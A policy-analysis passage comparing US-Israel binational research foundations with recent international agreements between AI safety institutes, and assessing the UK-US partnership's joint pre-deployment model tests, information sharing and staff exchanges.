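Most of the stalled agreements in Boekholt's study had no budget, and even agreements that work often depend on officials with other jobs. Two governments can address both problems by creating a binational foundation, which has its own income and paid staff and awards grants only to joint teams from both countries. The United States and Israel set up three of these foundations in the 1970s. The Binational Science Foundation (BSF) funds basic research, the Binational Industrial Research and Development Foundation (BIRD) funds companies, and the Binational Agricultural Research and Development Fund (BARD) funds agricultural science.

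### How the three foundations work

Each government paid half of every endowment, and the interest was supposed to pay for the grants. The endowment figures below come from the Economic Strategy Institute's *A Certain Future for the U.S.-Israel Technology Partnership*, written in about 2011. The information on recent BSF grants comes from the journalist Wagenheim, on BIRD grants from fundsforNGOs' *BIRD Foundation Funds Seven Israeli–American Innovation Projects* (2026), and on BARD grants from BARD itself.

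| | BSF | BIRD | BARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1972 | 1977 | 1978 |
| First endowment | $60 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| Endowment after 1984 | $100 million | $110 million | $110 million |
| Who can apply | Scientists at universities, hospitals and other non-profit bodies | Companies | Agricultural scientists |
| Recent grants | 179 projects, $29.25 million (2021) | 7 projects, $7.5 million (June 2026) | 26 projects plus fellowships, $13.2 million (2026) |

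The BSF's endowment still leaves it partly dependent on politics. The Israeli government holds the $100 million and, at the time of the Economic Strategy Institute's study, paid 15 per cent a year on it, or $15 million, under a formula agreed with the US government. A safe investment would have earned far less. A BSF presentation put the income at about $12 million and described the foundation as subsidised. Some later growth came from outside the endowment. In 2013 the BSF and the US National Science Foundation launched a joint programme, for which Israel's Council for Higher Education set aside about $56 million over five years, according to JNS's *Council for Higher Education earmarks $56 million for joint US-Israel research program*.

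Each government appoints five members of the BSF's board, which meets twice a year, according to Haring (2022) of the BSF. BIRD's board has three members from each side and also meets twice a year. The boards resemble joint committees, except that a small permanent staff carries on the work between meetings. The BIRD Foundation's *Impact Study 2002-2018* (2020) lists 11 employees, five of whom worked in business development, which includes finding partners for companies. The BSF spends 6 to 7 per cent on overheads, a much smaller share than Austria's travel programme, probably because the BSF's grants are far larger, averaging about $163,000 in 2021.

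At BARD, an American and an Israeli scientist write a proposal together. Outside experts review it, and a panel in each country then judges its scientific merit, its chances of success, the quality of the collaboration and the benefit to that country's agriculture. A committee of five Americans and five Israelis ranks the proposals that the panels recommend, and BARD funds as many as it can afford. *The External 20-year Review of BARD* (Stone, Barash and colleagues, 2000) also describes an unusual final check, in which researchers must submit a final report before they receive their last payment and BARD sends that report out for peer review.

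BIRD works more like an investor. It pays up to half of a project's costs, to a maximum of $1.5 million, according to the Israel Innovation Authority. If the product sells, the companies repay the grant. The amount they owe rises from 100 per cent of the grant if they repay within a year to 150 per cent if they take five years or more. By about 2011, companies in 384 of BIRD's 826 projects had made repayments, returning $91 million of the $290 million it had awarded.

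### Why a restricted fund changes what people do

Binational foundations require applicants to have a partner from the other country, while ordinary national funds let scientists choose whether to include a foreign partner. How much this requirement matters depends on what other funding the scientists can get. Stone and colleagues found that BARD was the most important source of longer-term agricultural research grants in Israel, so many Israeli scientists needed an American partner to compete for funding to work in their own country. Americans had more alternatives. Between 1985 and the review, 260 Israelis but only 36 Americans applied for BARD's postdoctoral fellowships, although Israelis may also have had stronger career reasons to go abroad.

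The incentive weakens when a larger fund becomes available. The Economic Strategy Institute reports that some Israeli researchers withdrew from BSF projects after winning European grants, because European rules did not let them keep both grants and the European money was better. The American share of Israel's international papers also fell between 1988 and 2003, while the European share rose. Three well-regarded foundations did not prevent this, which is unsurprising since the BSF could fund only about 100 new projects a year.

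A restricted fund can also encourage applicants to add a partner in name only. Stone and colleagues found that in some BARD projects the collaboration was "more apparent than real". BARD had recently begun to give more weight to the quality of collaboration when scoring proposals. A similar fund for AI safety would need such a check. It could, for example, ask applicants which parts of a test each institute's staff would carry out.

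A foundation's other advantage is that it does not need a new political decision every year. If ministers do nothing, a conventional agreement may get no money, but a foundation can still issue its next call for proposals. BARD held 22 rounds of applications between 1979 and 1999. Falling government contributions suggest that political support weakened towards the end of that period. The two governments began adding $2.5 million each to BARD's income in 1994, but by 1999 each was adding only $800,000. BARD funded fewer proposals but, unlike Austria's agreement with Italy, did not skip a year.

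The governments have also changed the foundations' rules without closing them. In 2020 they allowed grants to Israeli institutions in the West Bank and the Golan Heights, and in 2023 the Biden administration reversed the American position, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S.-Israel Binational Foundations*. BIRD and BARD were still approving projects in 2026.

An endowment gives little protection against inflation. BARD could fund an average of 27 per cent of proposals over its first 22 rounds, but the share had fallen to 20 per cent by 1998. In 2026 it awarded more money than in any of the previous 20 years but funded only 26 of 144 proposals, or 18 per cent. The value of BIRD's grants after inflation fell by a quarter between 2002 and 2018. A foundation that governments neglect seems to shrink slowly, whereas an agreement without a fund can stop at once.

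### What the evaluations found

The foundations chose the people who wrote most of the evaluations. Stone and colleagues reported to BARD's board, and BIRD's board commissioned its 2020 study from the consultancy Shaldor and the American policy expert David Cheney. The Economic Strategy Institute worked for all three foundations while they were seeking more money from Washington. None of the results they report compare grant recipients with similar researchers or companies that received no grant.

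Reviewers rated the scientific merit of 67 per cent of 520 completed BARD projects as outstanding or excellent, and only 2 per cent as poor. Researchers published about 1,900 papers from 380 projects, or about five per project. That is nearly twice the Austrian average, but BARD pays for the research itself and not just travel. Stone and colleagues could not say whether BARD did better than other funders, because they knew of none that collected similar figures.

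BARD's economic results depend heavily on a few successes. *Economic Evaluation of Selected BARD Projects*, by Norton, Mullen and colleagues, examined ten projects chosen from about 500 for their promising and measurable returns. The main review's results table puts their expected benefits by 2010 at $736 million, although its summary gives $783 million. Either figure is about four times the $186 million that BARD had spent on all 850 of its projects. This comparison is valid even though the ten were handpicked, because the benefits of a few projects can cover the cost of the rest. But the result can't be scaled up to the other 840 projects, as the review does when it suggests that the total could be several times higher.

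A more serious difficulty is deciding how much of the benefit to credit to BARD. For example, the Cornell University scientists who cloned a tomato gene for disease resistance in 1993 had grants from both BARD and the US agriculture department. The lead author also held a National Science Foundation fellowship, and New York State had paid for much of the laboratory. The economists estimated BARD's share where necessary, and they also had to forecast how many farmers would adopt each technology.

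A later review of BARD's first 40 years used 20 case studies and estimated $16.50 in benefits for every dollar spent, according to BARD. About four-fifths of the benefits went to countries other than the United States and Israel. Jewish Virtual Library puts BARD's total investment at $1.06 billion, presumably adjusted for inflation. Based on that figure, the two countries that paid for the research got back about $3 per dollar, which is still a good return if the benefits are correctly attributed to the research.

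Supporters of the BSF often cite its Nobel laureates. The Economic Strategy Institute counts 38 who took part in BSF projects, but its list includes Arthur Kornberg, Robert Hofstadter and Charles Townes, who won their prizes in 1959, 1961 and 1964, before the BSF existed. The total therefore partly reflects the foundation's ability to attract scientists who were already eminent. The 2004 chemistry prize is better evidence of the BSF's contribution. Avram Hershko and Aaron Ciechanover in Israel and Irwin Rose in California shared it for discovering how cells mark proteins for destruction, and the BSF had supported cooperation between their groups for about 15 years.

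The same study credits BIRD generously, mentioning that the US hockey team won nine gold medals in 12 world championships after adopting training software that BIRD had helped to fund. BIRD's own 2020 study, which surveyed 146 companies, is more useful on cooperation. It found that about 75 per cent of partnerships continued after the project, including the 32 per cent of companies that reported only informal communication. Another 40 per cent still did business together, and in 2 per cent of cases one partner had bought the other.

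Most of the American companies in BIRD's partnerships had not worked with an Israeli company before. Their joint work is therefore less likely to have gone ahead without a grant than the work in Austria's programme, where most partnerships were already established. Some of the companies BIRD funded might have found each other anyway.

The 2020 study also surveyed companies that had won a grant but never signed the contract, but the published summary doesn't give their answers separately, so readers can't use them as a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect anyway, since some of these companies probably turned the money down because the partnership was already in trouble.

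### Would committed governments have cooperated anyway?

Governments that put tens of millions of dollars into a joint foundation presumably already want to cooperate. BIRD grew out of a committee that the American and Israeli governments set up in 1974 to bring their economies closer, according to a history published by the BIRD Foundation. The same commitment could have led to visas, defence research and university exchanges, which would produce joint work without a foundation. On this view, the foundations result from good relations, and copying their design would do little for two governments that are less interested in cooperating.

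BARD's early history is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Applications and awards continued every year while the governments' contributions fell, so the fund had some effect of its own on when and how scientists worked together. But the United States and Israel remained close allies throughout. The foundations have survived neglect and a dispute over eligibility, but they have never faced a breakdown in relations like the one between the United States and China. Israel's willingness to pay a generous return on the BSF's endowment also suggests that Israel, at least, remained committed.

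Israel's agreements with other countries would allow a better test. Israel has joint funds with Canada (since 1994), Singapore (1997) and South Korea (2001), and both governments contribute equally to each. A German-Israeli foundation for scientific research, created in 1986, has an endowment of €211 million. With Australia, China, India, Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, Israel uses a looser model in which each country pays its own companies under its own rules. Researchers could compare joint projects under the two models, with Israel as a partner in both. The Economic Strategy Institute describes both models but does not compare their results. The comparison would still have a selection problem, because Israel may have reserved joint funds for the partners it expected most from.

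A binational foundation requires both governments to pay in advance, and the cost discourages those that want only a signing ceremony. Having such a foundation is therefore a good predictor of later output, though this may be partly because serious governments are more likely to set one up. Money from one side does not show the same commitment. The United States spent heavily on Russian science in the 1990s, but Russia had no equal stake in the programme.

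### Permanent staff and organisations that do little

The most systematic evidence on permanent staff comes from trade. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organisations that aimed to create free trade among their members, using records from 1948 to 2013. Gray used a standard economic model to predict trade among members from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Gray classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it had met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the main yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive.

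About 52 per cent of the organisations in the study were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. All of them had a secretariat at some point, so permanent staff do not guarantee results. An AI safety partnership whose officials keep meeting but never run a test would most resemble the zombies.

Gray argues that the difference lies in how good the staff are and how much freedom they have. Nobody has comparable records of staff quality, so Gray estimated it from the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for living in each secretariat's host city, assuming that talented people avoid unpleasant postings. The supplement is zero in Brussels, 25 per cent in Jakarta and 50 per cent in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Gray measured autonomy with an existing score that runs from 0, for no independent institutions, to 5, for independent institutions that make the main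 decisions. The score reflects what the staff could do in practice as well as what the treaty promised.

Organisations in more attractive cities and those with more autonomous staff were more likely to be alive. When Gray tested each condition separately, organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies, and those with less autonomous staff were more likely to be dead. Gray controlled for the members' wealth, their conflicts and how similarly they voted at the United Nations.

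However, crime and poverty that make a capital hard to live in may also make the surrounding region hard to trade in. Gray got similar results when measuring a city's appeal by its flight connections and when comparing organisations only within the same region, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Gray also thinks it unlikely that governments put an organisation in a remote city, or give it little power, because they never expected much from it, since nobody has to create an international organisation. The example given is the Caribbean trade body CARICOM, whose members chose Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. The founders could hardly have planned for conditions there to worsen, but they did, and a 2012 report found that the secretariat, which had once attracted the "cream of the crop", was struggling to fill senior posts. However, a government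 that signs a science agreement purely for diplomatic reasons might well set up a small secretariat because it expects little from it.

The study cannot show whether agreements with a secretariat do better than those without, because every organisation it covers had one at some point. It also covers only groups of three or more countries, and it measures success by trade, which companies carry out, whereas research staff have more direct control over their output. The findings suggest that a secretariat should have able staff and the authority to act, but they are weak evidence that two governments need to create one.

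*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a later policy brief, separates organisations whose members do not want action from those whose staff cannot deliver it. More resources help only the second kind. The brief also gives an example of a successful revival, which Boekholt's study lacked. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation was created to manage American aid under the Marshall Plan and had little to do once the aid ended. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, with new work on economic data and policy. The revival required members to want the change, as well as the forum they already had for negotiating it.

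### Separating the money from the staff

Money seems to determine how many joint projects a foundation supports. As BARD's income lost value, the number of proposals fell from 182 in 1989 to 125 in 1998, although its staff and procedures stayed much the same and grant holders were happy with both. In 2026 BARD received nearly twice as many proposals as the year before, after it moved all its funding into a programme that offers larger grants. Neither change proves that money was the cause, but both are consistent with the case of the Israeli scientists who left the BSF for larger European awards.

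The staff help most visibly by finding partners. BIRD's employees introduce companies that lack a partner to candidates in the other country, and BARD offers scientists similar help on request. A grant alone would be of little use to a company that knew nobody in the other country, though few companies would probably ask for an introduction without the prospect of a grant. Phillip Singerman, then at the US standards institute NIST, told Knowledge at Wharton that BIRD owed its success to its design, its evaluation system and its talented staff. NIST helps assess proposals to BIRD, so this is an insider's opinion.

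No study separates the effect of the foundations' money from the effect of their staff, because all three have had both from the start. Researchers could use BARD's records to estimate the effect of the money. BARD ranks its proposals and funds them until the budget runs out, so the teams just below the cutoff are probably almost as good as those just above it. If the teams just below it went on to write nearly as many joint papers, the grants added little. Measuring the staff's effect would take an experiment, such as introducing some companies to partners without offering them a grant.

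AI safety institutes already employ researchers and know their counterparts, so they need matchmaking less than BIRD's companies do. They are more likely to struggle because urgent domestic work takes priority over joint work. A modest budget that each institute could spend only on tests with the other would address this, as long as someone at each institute was responsible for spending it.

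## What the AI safety agreements commit governments to do

None of the eight agreements compared here gives AI safety institutes a joint budget or names anyone to run the partnership full time. A few of their terms are specific enough for an outsider to check. Britain is a party to six of the agreements, including the memorandum it signed with the United States on 1 April 2024.

Two of the eight are Technology Prosperity Deals, which the Trump administration signed with Britain and Japan in the autumn of 2025. Each covers several technologies and includes a short passage on the AI institutes. South Korea signed a similar deal. *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (White House, 2025) describes both Asian deals as "refocusing" the institutes' partnerships on standards and metrology, the science of measurement.

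Governments announced several of the agreements with a summary instead of the full text. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), for example, summarises the "key elements" of the memorandum with the United States. Officials may also have agreed unpublished annexes or work plans. "Not stated" in the table therefore means only that the public text or summary does not address the point.

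### The terms side by side

| Agreement | Named output | Deadline | Budget | Dedicated staff | Joint committee | Legal basis for sharing sensitive information | Review or expiry date | Both institutes running at signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US, April 2024 (summary) | At least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | National laws and contracts | Not stated | British yes, American still being set up |
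| Singapore-UK, November 2024 (summary) | Joint frameworks for safety testing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Frameworks planned | Not stated | Yes |
| Singapore-EU, November 2024 (summary) | Joint tests of general-purpose models, tools and benchmarks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| US-UK technology deal, September 2025 (full text) | Best practices in measurement and standards | None for the institutes | No funds committed | Not stated | Ministerial working group planned | National law and international obligations | Yearly review, no expiry date | Yes |
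| US-Japan technology deal, October 2025 (full text) | Best practices in measurement and standards | Not stated | No funds committed | Not stated | Not stated | Each side's existing law | Not stated | Yes |
| Australia-UK, May 2026 (summary) | Joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | British yes, Australian still being set up |
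| UK-Canada renewal, October 2026 (joint statement) | Interoperable standards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Five Eyes channels, no legal basis stated | Not stated | Yes |
| UK-Norway, November 2026 (full text) | Not stated | Not stated | Subject to available resources | Not stated | Not stated | Each side's laws and policies | Not stated | British yes, Norwegian not stated |

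The US-UK technology deal has the most formal arrangements for follow-up. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments plan to set up a ministerial working group within six months of the deal taking effect and to hold formal talks on progress every year. But the group would also oversee work on nuclear energy and quantum computing, and the AI institutes come last in a list of eight AI topics. With such a broad agenda, ministers are unlikely to notice if the institutes fail to carry out a test.

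No agreement in the table has an expiry date. Older science agreements often do, as *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) points out. In July 2024, for example, the United States and Japan extended theirs for only 18 months. An expiry date burdens officials with renegotiating the text, but it also makes them decide whether the cooperation is worth continuing. If an AI safety partnership has no expiry date, it can become inactive without anyone having to acknowledge it.

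The agreements contain little detail on sharing sensitive information. Britain and the United States plan to share it "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The contracts matter because the British institute depends on companies for early access to their models. If a developer's contract forbids the institute to pass results to a foreign government, a memorandum between governments will not override it. The Five Eyes channels in the UK-Canada renewal provide a secure route for sensitive reports, but presumably leave such contracts in place, and Norway, Singapore and Japan are not in the alliance. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024) mentions a more useful plan, for frameworks covering both information sharing and intellectual property, but gives no details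 of either.

Governments signed two of the agreements when one of the partner institutes was not yet fully running. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary who signed the 2024 memorandum, told TIME that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute. Australia's institute was also not yet fully running in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Signing early lets a new institute adopt its partner's methods before it has invested in its own, but an institute that is still hiring can hardly promise to run a test by a certain date.

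### What "explore", "intend" and "conduct" require

Most of the promises in these agreements use one verb for the action and another for how firmly the governments are committed to it. The British and American institutes, for example, "intend to perform" at least one joint test. They succeed only if a test takes place, but "intend" describes the governments' present plans. A government that later changes its plans breaks no legal duty, although it may annoy its partner.

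"Conduct" sets the same standard as "perform". Australia and Britain "aim to" conduct joint research, so one joint study would meet the commitment, and arguably so would a serious attempt that failed. "Explore" is a much weaker commitment. Officials who promise to explore staff exchanges could keep that promise by holding one meeting and deciding that security clearances make exchanges impractical.

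An agreement can use a strong verb such as "commit" and still require little if the verb that follows is weak. The ministers who signed the UK-Norway statement "committed to explore" cooperation in six areas, so they committed only to discussion. The UK-Canada renewal uses "will", which some governments treat as the language of obligation. But in the sentence on tests, the two sides "will expand the focus" of their technical cooperation, and the examples that follow include "exploring" coordinated evaluations, so they could keep that promise without testing anything.

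Britain, Norway, Japan and the United States have signed agreements with disclaimers saying the texts are not legally binding. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation, Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) rules out binding obligations under both domestic and international law. The public summary of the 2024 UK-US memorandum has no disclaimer, but it uses "intend" throughout, and Donelan used the same verb when reporting the agreement to the House of Commons in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). A government that stopped cooperating under a non-binding text would face no tribunal, penalty or other legal consequence, even under the US deals with Britain and Japan, which set a notice period of 180 days for leaving if the two sides cannot agree on a date.

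A non-binding promise can still have some effect, because it gives officials permission to spend time on the work and gives legislators something to ask about. In May 2026 a British member of Parliament asked what progress the government had made in setting up the working group with the United States. The minister's answer, published in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), was that ministers continued to discuss science and technology with the US administration. It did not mention the group, which suggests that the group had not met. It would be much harder to embarrass a minister over a promise to explore, and the member could ask such a specific question only because the two governments had named a body and a timetable.

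### One planned test and one plan to explore testing

The 2024 UK-US memorandum and the 2026 UK-Canada renewal show most clearly the difference this makes. Britain is a party to both, its institute carries out the work under both, and they cover much the same activities.

The British and American governments planned "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is specific enough that if the institutes announced a test, anyone could see that they had kept the promise. But the governments set no date, so a test in 2030 would count. They also did not choose a model, say which risks to test for, or commit to publishing the results.

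Choosing a publicly accessible model made the promise easier to keep, because both institutes could use it without negotiating early access and would have fewer confidentiality terms to follow when comparing results. It also made the test less valuable, because governments most want to know what a model can do before its developer releases it.

Britain and Canada, by contrast, speak of "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". "Exploring" is a weaker verb, and "coordinated" is looser than "joint". The British institute could test a model's hacking skills while the Canadian one tested its knowledge of biology, and they could then swap reports. This would save effort, as sharing battery data did for the American and Chinese vehicle researchers. But it would not show whether the two institutes get the same answer when they measure the same thing, which is one of the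 main reasons to work together.

The texts also differ on methods. Britain and the United States planned a shared approach to evaluations, including the underlying methods, infrastructure and processes, which would amount to shared practice if they achieved it. Britain and Canada plan regular exchanges about evaluation methods and best practice, which would still allow each institute to test in its own way.

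In other respects the Canadian text is as strong or stronger. Both partnerships only "explore" exchanging staff. Britain and Canada also plan to develop interoperable standards, and they name a channel for sensitive reports, which the British and American summary does not. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) has the same wording as the British announcement, so the vagueness about tests did not come from one government loosely summarizing a firmer deal.

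The renewal is no more specific than the first agreement, although by October 2026 the partnership between the two governments was more than two years old. The institutes may have chosen to do their joint testing through the wider network of institutes, they may have agreed on particular tests in private, or they may have lacked the staff. The wording fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence about what the institutes will do.

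British and American commitments on testing also became less specific. The two countries' 2025 technology deal does not mention a joint test. It has the institutes "working towards best practices" in measurement and improving their understanding of the most advanced models. The deal is firmer on staff exchanges, listing "exchanging talent" where the 2024 summary had only "explore personnel exchanges". Of the eight agreements, the 2024 memorandum is the oldest and still the only one whose promise to test includes a number.

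### The case for loose wording, and the case against

The most obvious reason to keep an agreement loose is speed. Britain and the United States signed their memorandum five months after announcing their institutes. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says that it took effect immediately and that both governments wanted a shared approach that could keep pace with the technology's risks. A binding treaty would probably have taken much longer, because it may need parliamentary approval, as Austria's science agreements did.

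Loose wording also lets a partnership adapt to new technology and new priorities. A text that named a particular model or test in 2024 would have been out of date within a year. By 2025 the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Trump administration wanted its partnerships to promote the use of AI. It could redirect the work with Japan without asking a legislature to amend anything. The Japanese text now gives the two institutes a "shared mission to promote AI innovation" by fostering secure and trustworthy AI. If the old aims had been binding, the administration might have abandoned the partnership.

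The third argument is that some of the work needs to stay secret. Institutes test whether models could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, and a detailed public work plan could reveal which dangers they are worried about or which companies have given them access to their models.

The same flexibility makes a partnership easy to neglect or to use as leverage. The US-UK technology deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, so the six-month deadline for the working group had no fixed starting point. In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the British side, the suspension came after the Americans pressed for trade concessions unrelated to technology. Michael Kratsios, the White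 House science adviser, hoped to resume work once Britain had made "substantial progress" on its trade commitments, TechInformed reports. The pause did not necessarily stop the institutes from working together under their 2024 memorandum, but it shows how an unrelated dispute can hold up an agreement that ties AI to trade.

Work under an agreement can be slow even when the agreement was signed quickly. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie that the 2025 deals could lead to significant collaboration if they get enough support. But new projects might have to go through a full proposal and review in each country, so they could take years to produce anything tangible. The State Department also went ahead with closing its office for science agreements, which leaves fewer people to follow up on progress. Institutes that employ their own testers can move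 faster than research funders, but they still need to be given time for the work.

The arguments for loose wording justify keeping an agreement non-binding and its details private, but they don't explain why so few of the texts contain a number or a date. The 2024 memorandum was quick to sign and revealed no secrets, yet it included a promise that outsiders could check. Committing to a number of joint tests each year would reveal no more, and the governments could drop the commitment later if it no longer made sense. Governments more likely left out such targets because the institutes are short of staff or because ministers dislike targets they might miss.

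Making the agreements binding would probably help less than adding such a target, because a government could fulfill a binding duty to "explore" by holding a meeting. The officials in Boekholt's study reported failures among both binding agreements and memoranda, and joint US-China research declined while the two countries' science agreement was in force.

### Safety, supply chains and defence

Governments also use the word "security" for agreements that have little to do with testing AI models. In November 2026 ten countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Japan, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for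 safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Radar Digital's headline for the declaration, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), could easily describe a pact between AI safety institutes.

The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. Its founding text, published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), covers minerals, chips, energy, data centres and investment. It lists advanced AI models among the technologies on which the partners might work together, but includes no plan to test them for dangerous abilities. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, calls it a non-binding declaration of intent and mainly a signal to the rest of the world.

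A supply-chain agreement protects AI technology from rivals and thieves, whereas a safety agreement deals with harm that the technology itself could cause. The two can overlap, since someone could use a stolen model in an attack. A reasonable way to tell them apart is by whether the agreement gives any work to the institutes that test models. Confusing them would distort any tally of what AI safety agreements contain. For example, Radar Digital reports that the San Francisco Declaration provides for five working groups, more than all eight agreements in the table combined.

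Defence is harder to separate from safety because governments sometimes put both in the same document. One item in the UK-Norway statement covers cooperation between the British AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. Under another, Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI will look for military systems to develop, test and use together. Both items mention testing, but the word probably means different things in each. A defence ministry mainly wants to know whether a system works well enough to use in the field, while a safety institute wants to know what harm a model could do. If the two countries built and tested a military drone together, that would be a real result of the statement, but it would not count as cooperation on AI safety.

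## What the UK-US partnership has delivered

The most specific promise in the 2024 memorandum was to run at least one joint test. The British and American institutes did so within eight months, publishing results on 19 November 2024 for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic. There is less public evidence that they carried out their other plans, for common methods, information sharing and staff exchanges. In September 2026 a dispute over access to new models strained the partnership.

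### Two joint tests in late 2024

The memorandum only called for testing a model that was already public, but the institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. Testing before release is harder because it needs the developer's help, but it gives the developer a chance to fix problems before anyone can exploit them. The results became public four weeks after the release. The American account is *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions the joint test, so the evidence doesn't come only from the two governments.

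The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards against misuse. The institutes published only the American results for biology.

The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explains the methods in detail over more than 40 pages. On hacking, each institute gave the model its own collection of challenges, which makes their scores hard to compare. If the model had solved 40 per cent of the American challenges and 55 per cent of the British ones, the British challenges might have been easier, or the British testers might have been better at getting the model to perform. To find out which, both institutes would have to run some of the same challenges. If they got the same score on those, the gap would come from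 the other challenges.

The institutes still have good reasons to divide the work. Two different sets of tests will probably uncover more dangers than the same set run twice, and institutes often have little time with a model before its release. But governments can't learn from separate tests whether the two institutes would reach the same result.

In December 2024 the institutes published the results of a second joint test. They had tested OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, on biology, hacking and software development. Within nine months of signing their agreement, the institutes had tested models from two of the leading developers.

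### Working alongside each other

The American institute has changed its name again since 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Both institutes kept working with the same companies, and in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of that work. The American institute found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them. The British institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic let both institutes test the safeguards on its models.

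These accounts show the two institutes cooperating with a developer more clearly than with each other. The institutes may have agreed on how to divide the work at OpenAI, or each may have done what it was good at. The companies also had an interest in showing that governments were checking their products. Still, the work led to repairs, which matter more to the public than whether the two governments signed the same report.

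### Methods, information and staff

The memorandum's broadest aim was a shared approach to testing. Donelan, the minister who signed it, said in a statement published by UK Parliament that the institutes would develop an "interoperable programme of work". Fully interoperable tests would let one institute rely on the other's results without repeating the work.

The first joint test fell short of that. To judge the model's safeguards, the American testers built their own automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. One grader might count a vague answer to a dangerous question as harmless, while a more cautious one might count it as a failure. If the British testers used a different grader, the two institutes could disagree about identical answers. But the technical report documents how the Americans built theirs, so British testers could copy it or allow for the difference.

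Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, has probably done more to spread common methods than the memorandum has. Its users include independent evaluators in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But two institutes that both use Inspect can still have different methods, because they may ask different questions or give the model a different number of attempts.

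The clearest case of information sharing came in June 2024, less than three months after the signing, when the British institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute. Anthropic disclosed this in its model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes the card. In its launch announcement, Anthropic linked the sharing to the memorandum. The American institute had not yet announced its own agreement with Anthropic, so the British results may have given it information it could not easily have obtained itself.

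The forum post also questions how useful those results were. It suggests that the British testers probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is an inference from silence, but the concern is reasonable, because if limited access had caused the testers to miss a dangerous ability, they would have passed a falsely reassuring result to Washington.

Outsiders know least about staff exchanges. A few testers could spend months at the other institute without anyone announcing it. The firmer wording on exchanges in the 2025 technology deal could mean that the scheme had succeeded and the governments hoped to continue it, or that it had never started.

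### What the memorandum added

Much of this cooperation might have happened without the memorandum. According to the UK government, the two countries had intended to work together since November 2023, five months before the signing. At the Bletchley Park summit that month, developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to a voluntary scheme for governments to test models before release, The Press and Journal reported. The British institute therefore already had a way to get access to models when the memorandum was signed.

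Some of the people involved also knew each other well. Geoffrey Irving, who became the British institute's chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American one in April 2024, had co-written a well-known paper in 2018. They hardly needed a memorandum to start talking, though they would have needed official permission to exchange confidential results.

The joint tests resulted more directly from the American institute's agreements with developers than from the UK-US memorandum. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The two institutes published their joint test of an Anthropic model less than three months later, and one of an OpenAI model soon after.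 Developers also gave the British institute access voluntarily, so each institute could have tested the same models without a memorandum between their governments.

Donelan thought that signing the memorandum had made a difference, telling TIME that it "formalizes" the cooperation already announced and "puts meat on the bones". She had an interest in promoting her own agreement, but the August agreements give her view some support, because officials evidently planned them with the partnership in mind. When the American institute announced them, it said it planned to give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with the British institute.

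The memorandum probably helped most with sharing test results. An official who asks whether results can go to a foreign government can be shown a signed document saying that both governments want this to happen. The developer would still have had to consent, and Anthropic might have done so without the memorandum. The June 2024 case is the best evidence for this effect because the company itself mentioned the memorandum and the American institute had no announced agreement of its own at the time.

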